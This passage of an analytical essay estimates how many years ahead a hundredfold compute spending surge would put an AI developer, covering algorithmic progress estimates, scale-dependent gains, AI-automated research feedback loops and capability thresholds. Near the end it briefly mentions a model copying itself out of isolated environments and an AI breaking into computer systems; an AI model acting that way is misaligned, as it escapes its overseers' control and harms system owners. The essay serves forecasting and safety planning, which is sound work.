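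Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He first suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. MIRI reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and the same median, and Shah withdrew that claim. He agreed that 3x was too low for what MIRI was measuring, and his own forecast for the following year implied a roughly 13x fall in compute.

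Despite this disagreement, the estimates imply fairly similar gains from a surge. The table uses compute growth of 5x a year. The ranges in brackets are not strictly comparable because the sources define them differently.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Gross years from a hundredfold surge |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 1.7 (0.8 to 2.3) |
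| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x to 50x) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Epoch AI's review | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1.2 (0.8 to 2.0) |
| MIRI, overall estimate | 20x (2x to 200x) | 1.0 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57x | 0.8 |

The highest central estimate of algorithmic progress is 19 times the lowest, but replacing the lowest with the highest only cuts the gain in years by about half. This is because the formula uses logarithms and compute growth sets a minimum speed for the trend. The surge would be worth the full 2.9 years only if algorithmic progress were negligible.

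### Cheaper copies and better models

Some of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of algorithmic progress as one. Catch-up progress is how quickly other developers can reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. MIRI draws this distinction and says its estimate is for catch-up progress.

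The two can differ a lot because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, using about 3% of the training compute. Measured as catch-up, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and distilling BERT does not give developers a way to build a much better model with BERT's original budget. Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible.

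Converting a surge into years requires the rate of frontier progress, because the surge would produce a model better than any other. The years gained are the time the leading developers would otherwise have taken to produce one as good. How cheaply someone could later copy today's models affects how long the surge's result would stay exclusive, but not how far ahead of schedule it would be.

The capability scale allows a rough test of whether algorithmic progress of 60x a year could also apply at the frontier. Together with compute growth of 5x, it would make effective compute grow 300x a year. At the average slope of 0.168, the frontier would then rise 0.96 units a year, but the observed rate is 0.55. Even the slope for LLaMA 3.1, the flattest of the three families, would give 0.68, just above the top of the confidence interval. Algorithmic progress of 6x would give 0.57 at the average slope,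 close to the observed rate. The test depends on the same twelve models as before, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress at the frontier is 4x or 15x a year, but it is evidence against using 60x in the conversion.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress and compute growth are separate and can be multiplied. If so, a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. The older estimate of about 3x a year implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test the assumption, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations responsible for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

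They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and swapped individual components for alternatives, several of them older. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, made training 1.17 times as efficient. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44x gain, and changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67x gain. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal values. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made almost no difference.

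The individual gains also didn't multiply. If they had, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. In a direct comparison, it was 7.9 times as efficient. The researchers suggest an analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run terribly, partly because its other parts weren't built for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

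Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for the innovations they hadn't tested, but the total was still below 100x, far short of 22,000x. To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. For both, the part of the loss above its floor fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The Transformer improves faster as compute grows, so its advantage depends on the size of the run.

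The two exponents determine how quickly the advantage grows. To match an LSTM that uses compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.28, so each hundredfold increase in C makes the Transformer's advantage about 3.6 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9x at a loss that small models could reach and 29x at a lower loss.

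The switch to early Transformers accounts for a gain of 352x when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. Splitting compute between model size and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues recommended, multiplies that by 3.7, and this factor also grows with scale. Everything else in the analysis contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would have brought a gain of only about 20x.

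Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady stream of new algorithms may therefore have come from using a few innovations at ever larger scale. In that case, the measured rate depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers with one further improvement that gives a constant 2x efficiency gain. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

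### Why this makes a surge worth more

Scale-dependent gains move the answer back towards 2.9 years. If part of the measured algorithmic progress happens only because compute grows, a surge in compute brings that part forward too, but the formula counts it only in the trend.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of this effect with figures from an earlier version of the MIT study. In those figures, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155x if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the progress depended on larger training runs.

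If half of the 6x annual algorithmic progress, measured logarithmically, also depends on scale, that half is a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Each 5x increase in compute then multiplies effective compute by 5 × 2.4, or about 12. A hundredfold surge equals 2.9 of these steps, which multiply effective compute by about 1,300. Effective compute still grows 30x a year on trend, so the surge is worth 2.1 gross years instead of 1.4. With 3x algorithmic progress, the same calculation gives 2.3 years instead of 1.7. If all algorithmic progress depended on scale, the surge would be worth the original 2.9 years.

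There are reasons not to apply this correction in full. The LSTM experiments used at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than the design of the network. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models and datasets from 2019 with recent ones. On a reading of the results that they call naive, most of the progress came from data.

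The largest scale-dependent gain in the study also came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which the industry has already made. The frontier models behind the estimate of 6x a year are Transformers, so the switch can't explain their progress. The slope used in the direct conversion was measured on Transformers, so it already includes whatever they gain from scale. The 1.4 years would be too low only if newer methods gained more from extra compute than Meta's LLaMA models did. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't have the data to test it, and the newest of their three model families had the flattest slope.

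Some evidence suggests that newer methods do help more at larger scale. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The MIT researchers treated this as a constant 2x improvement, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain was larger and grew with compute. One found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models works better at large scale, because a model learns from its successes and a weak model has too few of them. It found no conclusive measurements.

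If such methods raised the slope by half, from 0.168 to 0.25, a hundredfold surge would be worth 2.1 years of progress at the present frontier rate.

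## The view that a surge also speeds up algorithmic progress

The estimate of 1.7 gross years assumes that algorithms improve at their usual pace however much a developer spends. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. If a surge also multiplied the compute for experiments, better algorithms should follow after a delay and add to the gain from the larger training run.

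### From experiments to algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how much AI progress would slow down if compute growth did. The same model can describe a surge. Its first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast algorithms improve:

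dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up as E grows. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the pace of research. If λ is smaller, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra experiments duplicate each other. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. With a fixed stock of chips, growth slows as A rises. If experimental compute grows steadily, A settles at the growth rate that keeps this ratio constant:

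growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so 5x a year counts as ln 5, or 1.61. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to it:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The slope s is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so s must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts the first AI with a one-month time horizon in 2033, four years later than the simple trend.

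The researchers tested whether s is constant. If it is, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute among models trained with the same methods, with the same slope for different families. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. When they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

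The largest models fell below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss, using the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. This raised the line's R² to 0.949, but some of the levelling-off remained, and a curve that flattens fitted better, with an R² of 0.972.

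The number of years a surge buys depends on the second equation, which links experiments to algorithms and which the Llama and Qwen data don't test. The shape of this curve doesn't affect that number, and neither does the exponent in the loss laws.

The second equation also rests on the strong assumption that only experimental compute limits the pace of research, so extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, would not speed it up. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins.

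### A lasting surge in both kinds of compute

Whitfill and colleagues don't apply their model to a surge, so the figures below come from a simple arithmetic extension of it.

On trend, A rises in step with E^(λ/β). Suppose a surge lifts experimental compute to M times its trend level and keeps it there. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually reaches M^(λ/β) times its own trend level. The training run is also M times larger, so effective compute is M^(1+λ/β) times its trend level. In a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of g^(1+λ/β). The exponents cancel:

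gross years = (1 + λ/β) ln M / ((1 + λ/β) ln g) = ln M / ln g

This is the same formula as in the simple argument. Algorithmic progress drops out because in this model compute growth causes it, so a surge in both kinds of compute brings it forward too.

If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68. When the surge begins, only the training run is larger, and a hundredfold increase in compute is worth 1.7 years of progress. In the long run, algorithms also become 23 times as efficient as they would have been on trend. Effective compute is then about 2,300 times its trend level, which is worth 2.9 years.

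How quickly the gain moves from 1.7 to 2.9 years depends on λ. After t years, the ratio of algorithmic efficiency to its trend level is

[M^λ − (M^λ − 1) × g^(−λt)]^(1/β)

The table shows how far ahead of trend a hundredfold surge puts a developer at different times after the extra compute arrives.

| λ | At once | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
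| 1 | 1.7 years | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 years | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The first row, where λ is 1, is hard to believe. It implies that running a hundred times as many experiments initially makes algorithms improve a hundred times as fast. But an experiment that takes two weeks still takes two weeks if 99 others run beside it, and researchers need its results before they can design the next one. At λ = 0.2, algorithms initially improve only 2.5 times as fast, which is easier to believe. None of the rows includes the time needed to train a new model with the better algorithms.

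In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, where they share the weight that had all gone to experimental compute. If researchers have half the weight, their number normally grows as fast as compute, and a surge doesn't increase it, the long-run gain is 2.3 years. But staff numbers grow more slowly than compute. At the paper's figure for OpenAI, 1.6x a year, the gain is 2.6 years, because compute must then have produced more of the past progress. The appendix also cites an estimate that researchers have about two-thirds of the weight at OpenAI, which would make the gain 2.4 years.

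### One training run or the whole research budget

A surge spent on a single training run would add only the immediate 1.7 years of progress, because the developer would run no more experiments than before. A surge spent only on experiments would add nothing at first and 1.2 years in the long run.

Scaling up experiments along with the final training run costs far more than scaling up the run alone. If a developer's normal run costs $500 million and final runs take 10% of its research compute, the share estimated for OpenAI in 2024, it spends another $4.5 billion on experiments. Making the run a hundred times larger would cost $50 billion, and scaling up the experiments by the same factor would bring the total to $500 billion.

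The comparison changes when the budget is fixed. Paying for the hundredfold run without spending more on experiments raises the developer's total from $5 billion to $54.5 billion. With the same total, the developer could instead multiply both training and experiment compute by about 11. That is worth 1.5 years in the long run, slightly less than the 1.7 years the single run delivers at once. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, scaling both is slightly better, at 1.5 years against 1.4. The speedup in algorithmic progress is therefore a reason to expect more from a very large surge, but only a weak reason to take money away from the training run.

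The surge also has to last. To stay at a hundred times the trend, the developer must buy five times as much compute the following year. If it stops buying, its lead shrinks to 20 times the trend after a year and 4 times after two. Once the big run is finished, the developer can run experiments on any chips it bought, but it has to return those it rented.

### Using the compute to run AI researchers

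Chips can also run trained AI systems (inference), and those systems can do research. This is the basis for the stronger claim that a surge speeds up algorithmic progress too. In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, AI takes over work that includes AI research, which produces better algorithms and so raises effective compute further. In such a model, a surge helps in two ways, because the larger training run produces a more capable AI researcher and the extra chips can run more copies of it.

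Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how fast ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of one AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the chips can support two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, two researchers need three months to write the six and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18, so each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

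Forethought summarises this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without new hardware, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion; if it is below 1, progress slows down. When the effort comes from AI systems whose number rises in proportion to A, r is the same ratio λ/β, applied to research labour instead of experimental compute.

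Past data on human researchers give a rough idea of r. Forethought reports central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4). It raises these to a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software, because the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training and new AI capabilities. It then lowers the guess to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments.

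In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use estimates of r from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates may be too high, because compute was growing rapidly during the period they cover.

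The condition r > 1 doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so in these models a surge can only speed up research for a while. It can't make a loop sustain itself if it would otherwise die out. The temporary effect may still be large. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and software initially takes a month to double. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. A surge could have a permanent effect if more capable AI also raised r, but nobody has measured whether it does.

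### Experiments as the bottleneck

A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. Economists describe how well labour can replace compute with the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by designing them better. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, so adding AI researchers without more compute soon achieves little.

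Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee, and the strength of that response gives the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

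They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be close to the size of the largest models. In that version, the number of near-frontier experiments matters, and it is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of the frontier training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

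The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They call research compute their coarsest variable, and they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs suggests that this assumption could be far off.

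The second version also undermines the case for 2.9 years. If a surge multiplies research compute and the frontier run's compute by 100, their ratio doesn't change, so the developer can do no more near-frontier experiments than before. The gain would then stay at 1.7 years. If the whole surge went to one run, the developer could do only a hundredth as many experiments at the new scale, which could slow its later progress.

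The truth probably lies between the two versions, because researchers can learn something about large models from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But if researchers can only extrapolate across a fixed ratio of compute, the experiments they need still grow with frontier models, and the bottleneck in the second version remains. To remove it, they would have to extrapolate across larger ratios as models grew.

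Forethought's debate is about progress on fixed hardware, whereas a spending surge adds chips. If experiments are the bottleneck and small ones are informative, the new chips let the AI researchers run more of them. This boosts the feedback loop, even if it couldn't have sustained itself on fixed hardware.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiplied three quantities:

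return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of ln(compute)

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They took both to be 3x a year, so the return is 1. They used 6.5 points for the last factor, which is the slope they found when comparing models in Epoch's data. One more index point would then have to make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself, since 1 / 6.5 is 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

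The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, but in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the effect, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

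The 15% threshold is sensitive to its inputs, so the gap between it and 9% is uncertain. If algorithmic progress is 10x a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's review, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But the slope that Ho and colleagues measured within model families is equivalent to only about 4 index points per unit of ln(compute), which would raise the threshold to 25%. Either change is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

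The laboratories report rapid automation of their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months.

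The share of work automated is different from the resulting speedup, however. Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 26% of them instantly. If the staff move to the other 74%, output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. At 90% automation, output rises tenfold. Research could therefore speed up modestly for a long time and then sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks.

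METR also gathered direct evidence on what more spending on AI agents buys, by having them look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. This was one task, and the results will change as agents improve, but for now they suggest that spending a hundred times as much on AI agents would produce far less than a hundred times as much research.

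Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the loop needs AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do the tasks it has already taken over with less and less compute. If only the share grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover ever more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. He calculated a return like Forethought's r for each requirement, and both returns must exceed 1.

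The return was 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for the share of tasks and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it may make the loop look stronger than it is.

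Tadepalli's result suggests that a surge would help the loop where it is weakest. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5x a year, or 0.92 in natural log terms. Running AI researchers on a hundred times as many chips would therefore increase the number of copies as much as five years of efficiency gains (ln 100 / 0.92). But this increase would happen only once, and the loop can sustain itself only if efficiency keeps rising fast enough afterwards.

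### When the trend no longer holds still

To convert a surge into years, we divide the progress it buys by a steady annual rate of progress. A feedback loop that speeds up research without sustaining itself makes that rate harder to estimate, but the conversion still works. If the loop sustains itself, the rate keeps rising, and the answer depends on when someone measures the rate.

The calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how badly converting a surge into years of progress can fail, because the developer's lead keeps growing. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with 3.4 years at today's pace, so a developer whose surge started the loop would be two years ahead of the old trend. The next nine would take only about six weeks and put it more than five years ahead. In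 the model, efficiency becomes infinite before the end of the second year. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but nobody knows at what level of efficiency.

For such a surge, it is more useful to estimate how much earlier the loop begins. Suppose the loop begins at a certain level of effective compute, and a hundredfold run reaches that level 1.7 years early, minus the time needed to deliver the run. Other developers would reach the same level on the old schedule. By then, the leader could have made more progress than the industry made in the previous decade, despite starting less than two years ahead.

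If the loop is already running everywhere when the surge begins, the surge buys less time. Suppose algorithmic progress speeds up from 3x a year to ten times that rate in logarithmic terms, while compute still grows 5x a year. A hundredfold larger training run would then put its developer only about four months ahead.

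## The view that thresholds make a few years matter more than they seem

A lead of three years could still bring a sudden change. If AI gains some decisive ability at a particular level of compute, the first model above that level might cost about as much as the last one below it but have very different consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, has long defended this possibility, including in a written debate with Christiano in 2021.

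### The uranium pile

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding bricks raises k because each neutron passes more uranium atoms before it escapes.

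If k is below 1, each neutron starts a chain that dies out. The chain contains on average 1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Once k reaches 1, the sum has no limit. Raising k by only 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that settles at a steady level into one that keeps growing until someone stops it.

Fermi's team approached this point by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the number would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, before the team shut the reaction down. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after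 a delay. If k had been another 0.6% higher, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For an AI that improves itself, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky thought an AI might pass k = 1 "just by adding vastly more computing power", as a pile does when someone adds more of the same bricks. He imagined an incautious group, excited by early results, running its design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He thought there was almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

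At growth of 5x a year, a hundred-thousandfold surge is worth 7.2 gross years. A surge that large from Grok 4's cost would take $50 trillion. But a group testing a new design would start from a much smaller run. If the test used 10²² FLOP, scaling it up a hundred-thousandfold would take 10²⁷ FLOP, about what a leading run used in 2026. That jump requires a design that nobody has yet tried at full scale, but no unusual spending, so it differs from a surge in the budget of the largest run.

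Yudkowsky also dismissed attempts to predict AI from when computers will reach some fixed speed, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do. A threshold is therefore more likely to be a level of effective compute than a fixed number of operations. It may also be a rate of improvement rather than an amount, as it is in the research feedback loop, where Tadepalli finds that efficiency progress is "on the knife-edge" of being fast enough.

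### Why the shape of the curve doesn't matter

A threshold would make capability rise very steeply with compute at one point, but it would not change the number of years that a surge buys.

Let f be that curve, so a run with C operations produces a model of capability f(C). The surge produces a model of capability f(M × C), and after t years the largest run on trend produces one of capability f(C × gᵗ). If f always rises with compute, the two capabilities are equal only when M × C = C × gᵗ, which again gives t = ln M / ln g.

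The result no longer depends on the function f, so it holds whether capability rises with the logarithm of compute, in proportion to compute, or almost entirely at one point. The table compares two invented curves, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The steep one is S-shaped and passes 50 when the largest run is 50 times today's.

| Largest run compared with today's | Date on trend (5x a year) | Capability on a logarithmic curve | Capability on a steep curve |
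|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Now | 0 | 0 |
| 5x | 1 year | 35 | 0 |
| 25x | 2 years | 70 | 6 |
| 100x | 2.9 years | 100 | 94 |

On both curves, a hundredfold surge produces today the model that the trend would produce in 2.9 years. On the steep curve, nearly all the improvement comes in the last ten months of that period. The gain can never be more than 2.9 years, but it can be less if a curve has a completely flat stretch, because the trend reaches the same capability at the start of that stretch.

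The same reasoning works for effective compute. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a hundredfold surge is worth 1.7 years whether or not a threshold falls within that time. So even if there are thresholds, a project still can't get decades ahead by spending alone. Thresholds are only a reason to doubt that a lead of a few years must have small effects.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, bases its safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time, since those inputs might themselves grow much faster. A spending surge makes computing power grow much faster, so AI could improve smoothly with computing power and still appear to jump over time.

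### Inputs that take time

The conversion does fail if capability depends on something that money can't bring forward. If the trend continued, a model trained 2.9 years later would have the same compute as the surge model but would also benefit from 2.9 more years of data, practical experience and ideas.

Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula gives a sense of how much data matters. In their recipe, a run with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute has ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and its loss is 1.81. If the developer could find no more text and put all the extra compute into a larger model, the loss would be 1.87. A run with only eight times Chinchilla's compute would reach the same loss by increasing parameters and text equally. The hundredfold surge would then be worth 1.3 years of compute growth instead of 2.9. Developers can reuse text or generate more with other models,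 so a real shortage would probably reduce the gain by less than this.

People gain practical experience with AI models by using them, which takes time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that users may discover abilities in a model that its developer overlooked. If a model arrived on schedule, people would already have spent years making such discoveries about its predecessors and building tools and working habits around them. Users of a model that arrived early because of a spending surge would have to start from what they had learned about much weaker systems.

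New ideas are the third input. Algorithmic progress, which lowers the estimate from 2.9 years to 1.7, already accounts for many of them. Some ideas may also depend on studying large models, in which case researchers could find them only after the surge.

These delays make a surge less likely to cross thresholds that depend on the slow inputs. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. This would change little, because most of the time between a design and a vaccination is spent getting permission. Even a much more capable AI would not speed up medicine abruptly unless the rules changed too. But an AI would not need permission to break into computer systems, so crossing a threshold in that ability could matter as soon as training finished.

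### The odds of crossing a threshold

Nobody knows whether a decisive threshold lies ahead, so any calculation of the odds is only an illustration. Suppose there is exactly one, equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten years of trend growth. A hundredfold surge in compute, which equals about 2.9 years of growth at 5x a year, would then have a 29% chance of crossing it.

The result changes in simple ways with the assumptions:

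| Assumption | Chance that a hundredfold surge crosses a threshold |
|---|---|
| One threshold in the next ten trend years | 29% |
| The same, but only a 50% chance that it exists | 14% |
| Three independent thresholds | 64% |
| One threshold in effective compute, with algorithms improving 3x a year | 17% |

Yudkowsky suggested setting such odds with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. If n years have passed without the event, the rule gives it a probability of 1 / (n + 2) in the next year and m / (n + m + 1) within the next m years. Yudkowsky applied the idea to each new advance in AI and concluded that the next one had much less than a 50% chance of starting an intelligence explosion, although the chance that some advance would do so within a few decades was much higher.

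The rule gives figures similar to those in the table when applied to years of compute growth. If AI has crossed no such threshold in the six years since 2020, the chance of crossing one in the next three years of growth is 3/10, or 30%. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 gives fourteen years and a chance of 3/18, or 17%. The starting date is arbitrary, and so is the rule's assumption that nothing else is known about the event.

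Ordinary growth would also cross a threshold in this range, only later. In the first row of the table, there is a 29% chance that it would do so within 2.9 years. The surge would bring that date forward by about 1.4 years on average, and by the full 2.9 years only if the threshold lies at the end of the jump.

Delivery time reduces this probability further. If the developer needs a year to assemble the chips and train the model, other developers will by then have crossed any threshold that lies in the first year of growth. The surge lets the developer cross first only if the threshold lies in the remaining 1.9 years, which has a probability of 19%.

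### The models that nobody trains

Besides bringing a threshold forward, a surge could skip the smaller models that a developer might otherwise train first. On trend, training compute doubles about every five months, so a developer could train models with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times today's compute before reaching 100 times. If a threshold lies somewhere between today's compute and 100 times that amount, the last model below it would typically have about 70% of the compute needed to cross it. With a surge straight to 100 times, the last model below the threshold would be today's, which would typically have about 10%.

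*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why the missing models would matter. DeepMind wants to test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. For example, it plans to improve its detection of misuse before models get better at cyberattacks, and to strengthen the isolated environments where models run before a model could copy itself out of them. Both plans assume that developers will anticipate dangerous abilities.

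DeepMind accepts that there will be some surprises, and says it could cope with them if they were rare, confined to narrow abilities, and smaller than, for example, a jump from complete failure at a task to reliable success. A single surge would be rare, but it would probably improve many abilities at once, and whether any of them went from failure to reliable success would depend on the curve. DeepMind's report finds that very large jumps in test results are uncommon, but this applies especially to small increases in compute, and a hundredfold surge is a large increase.

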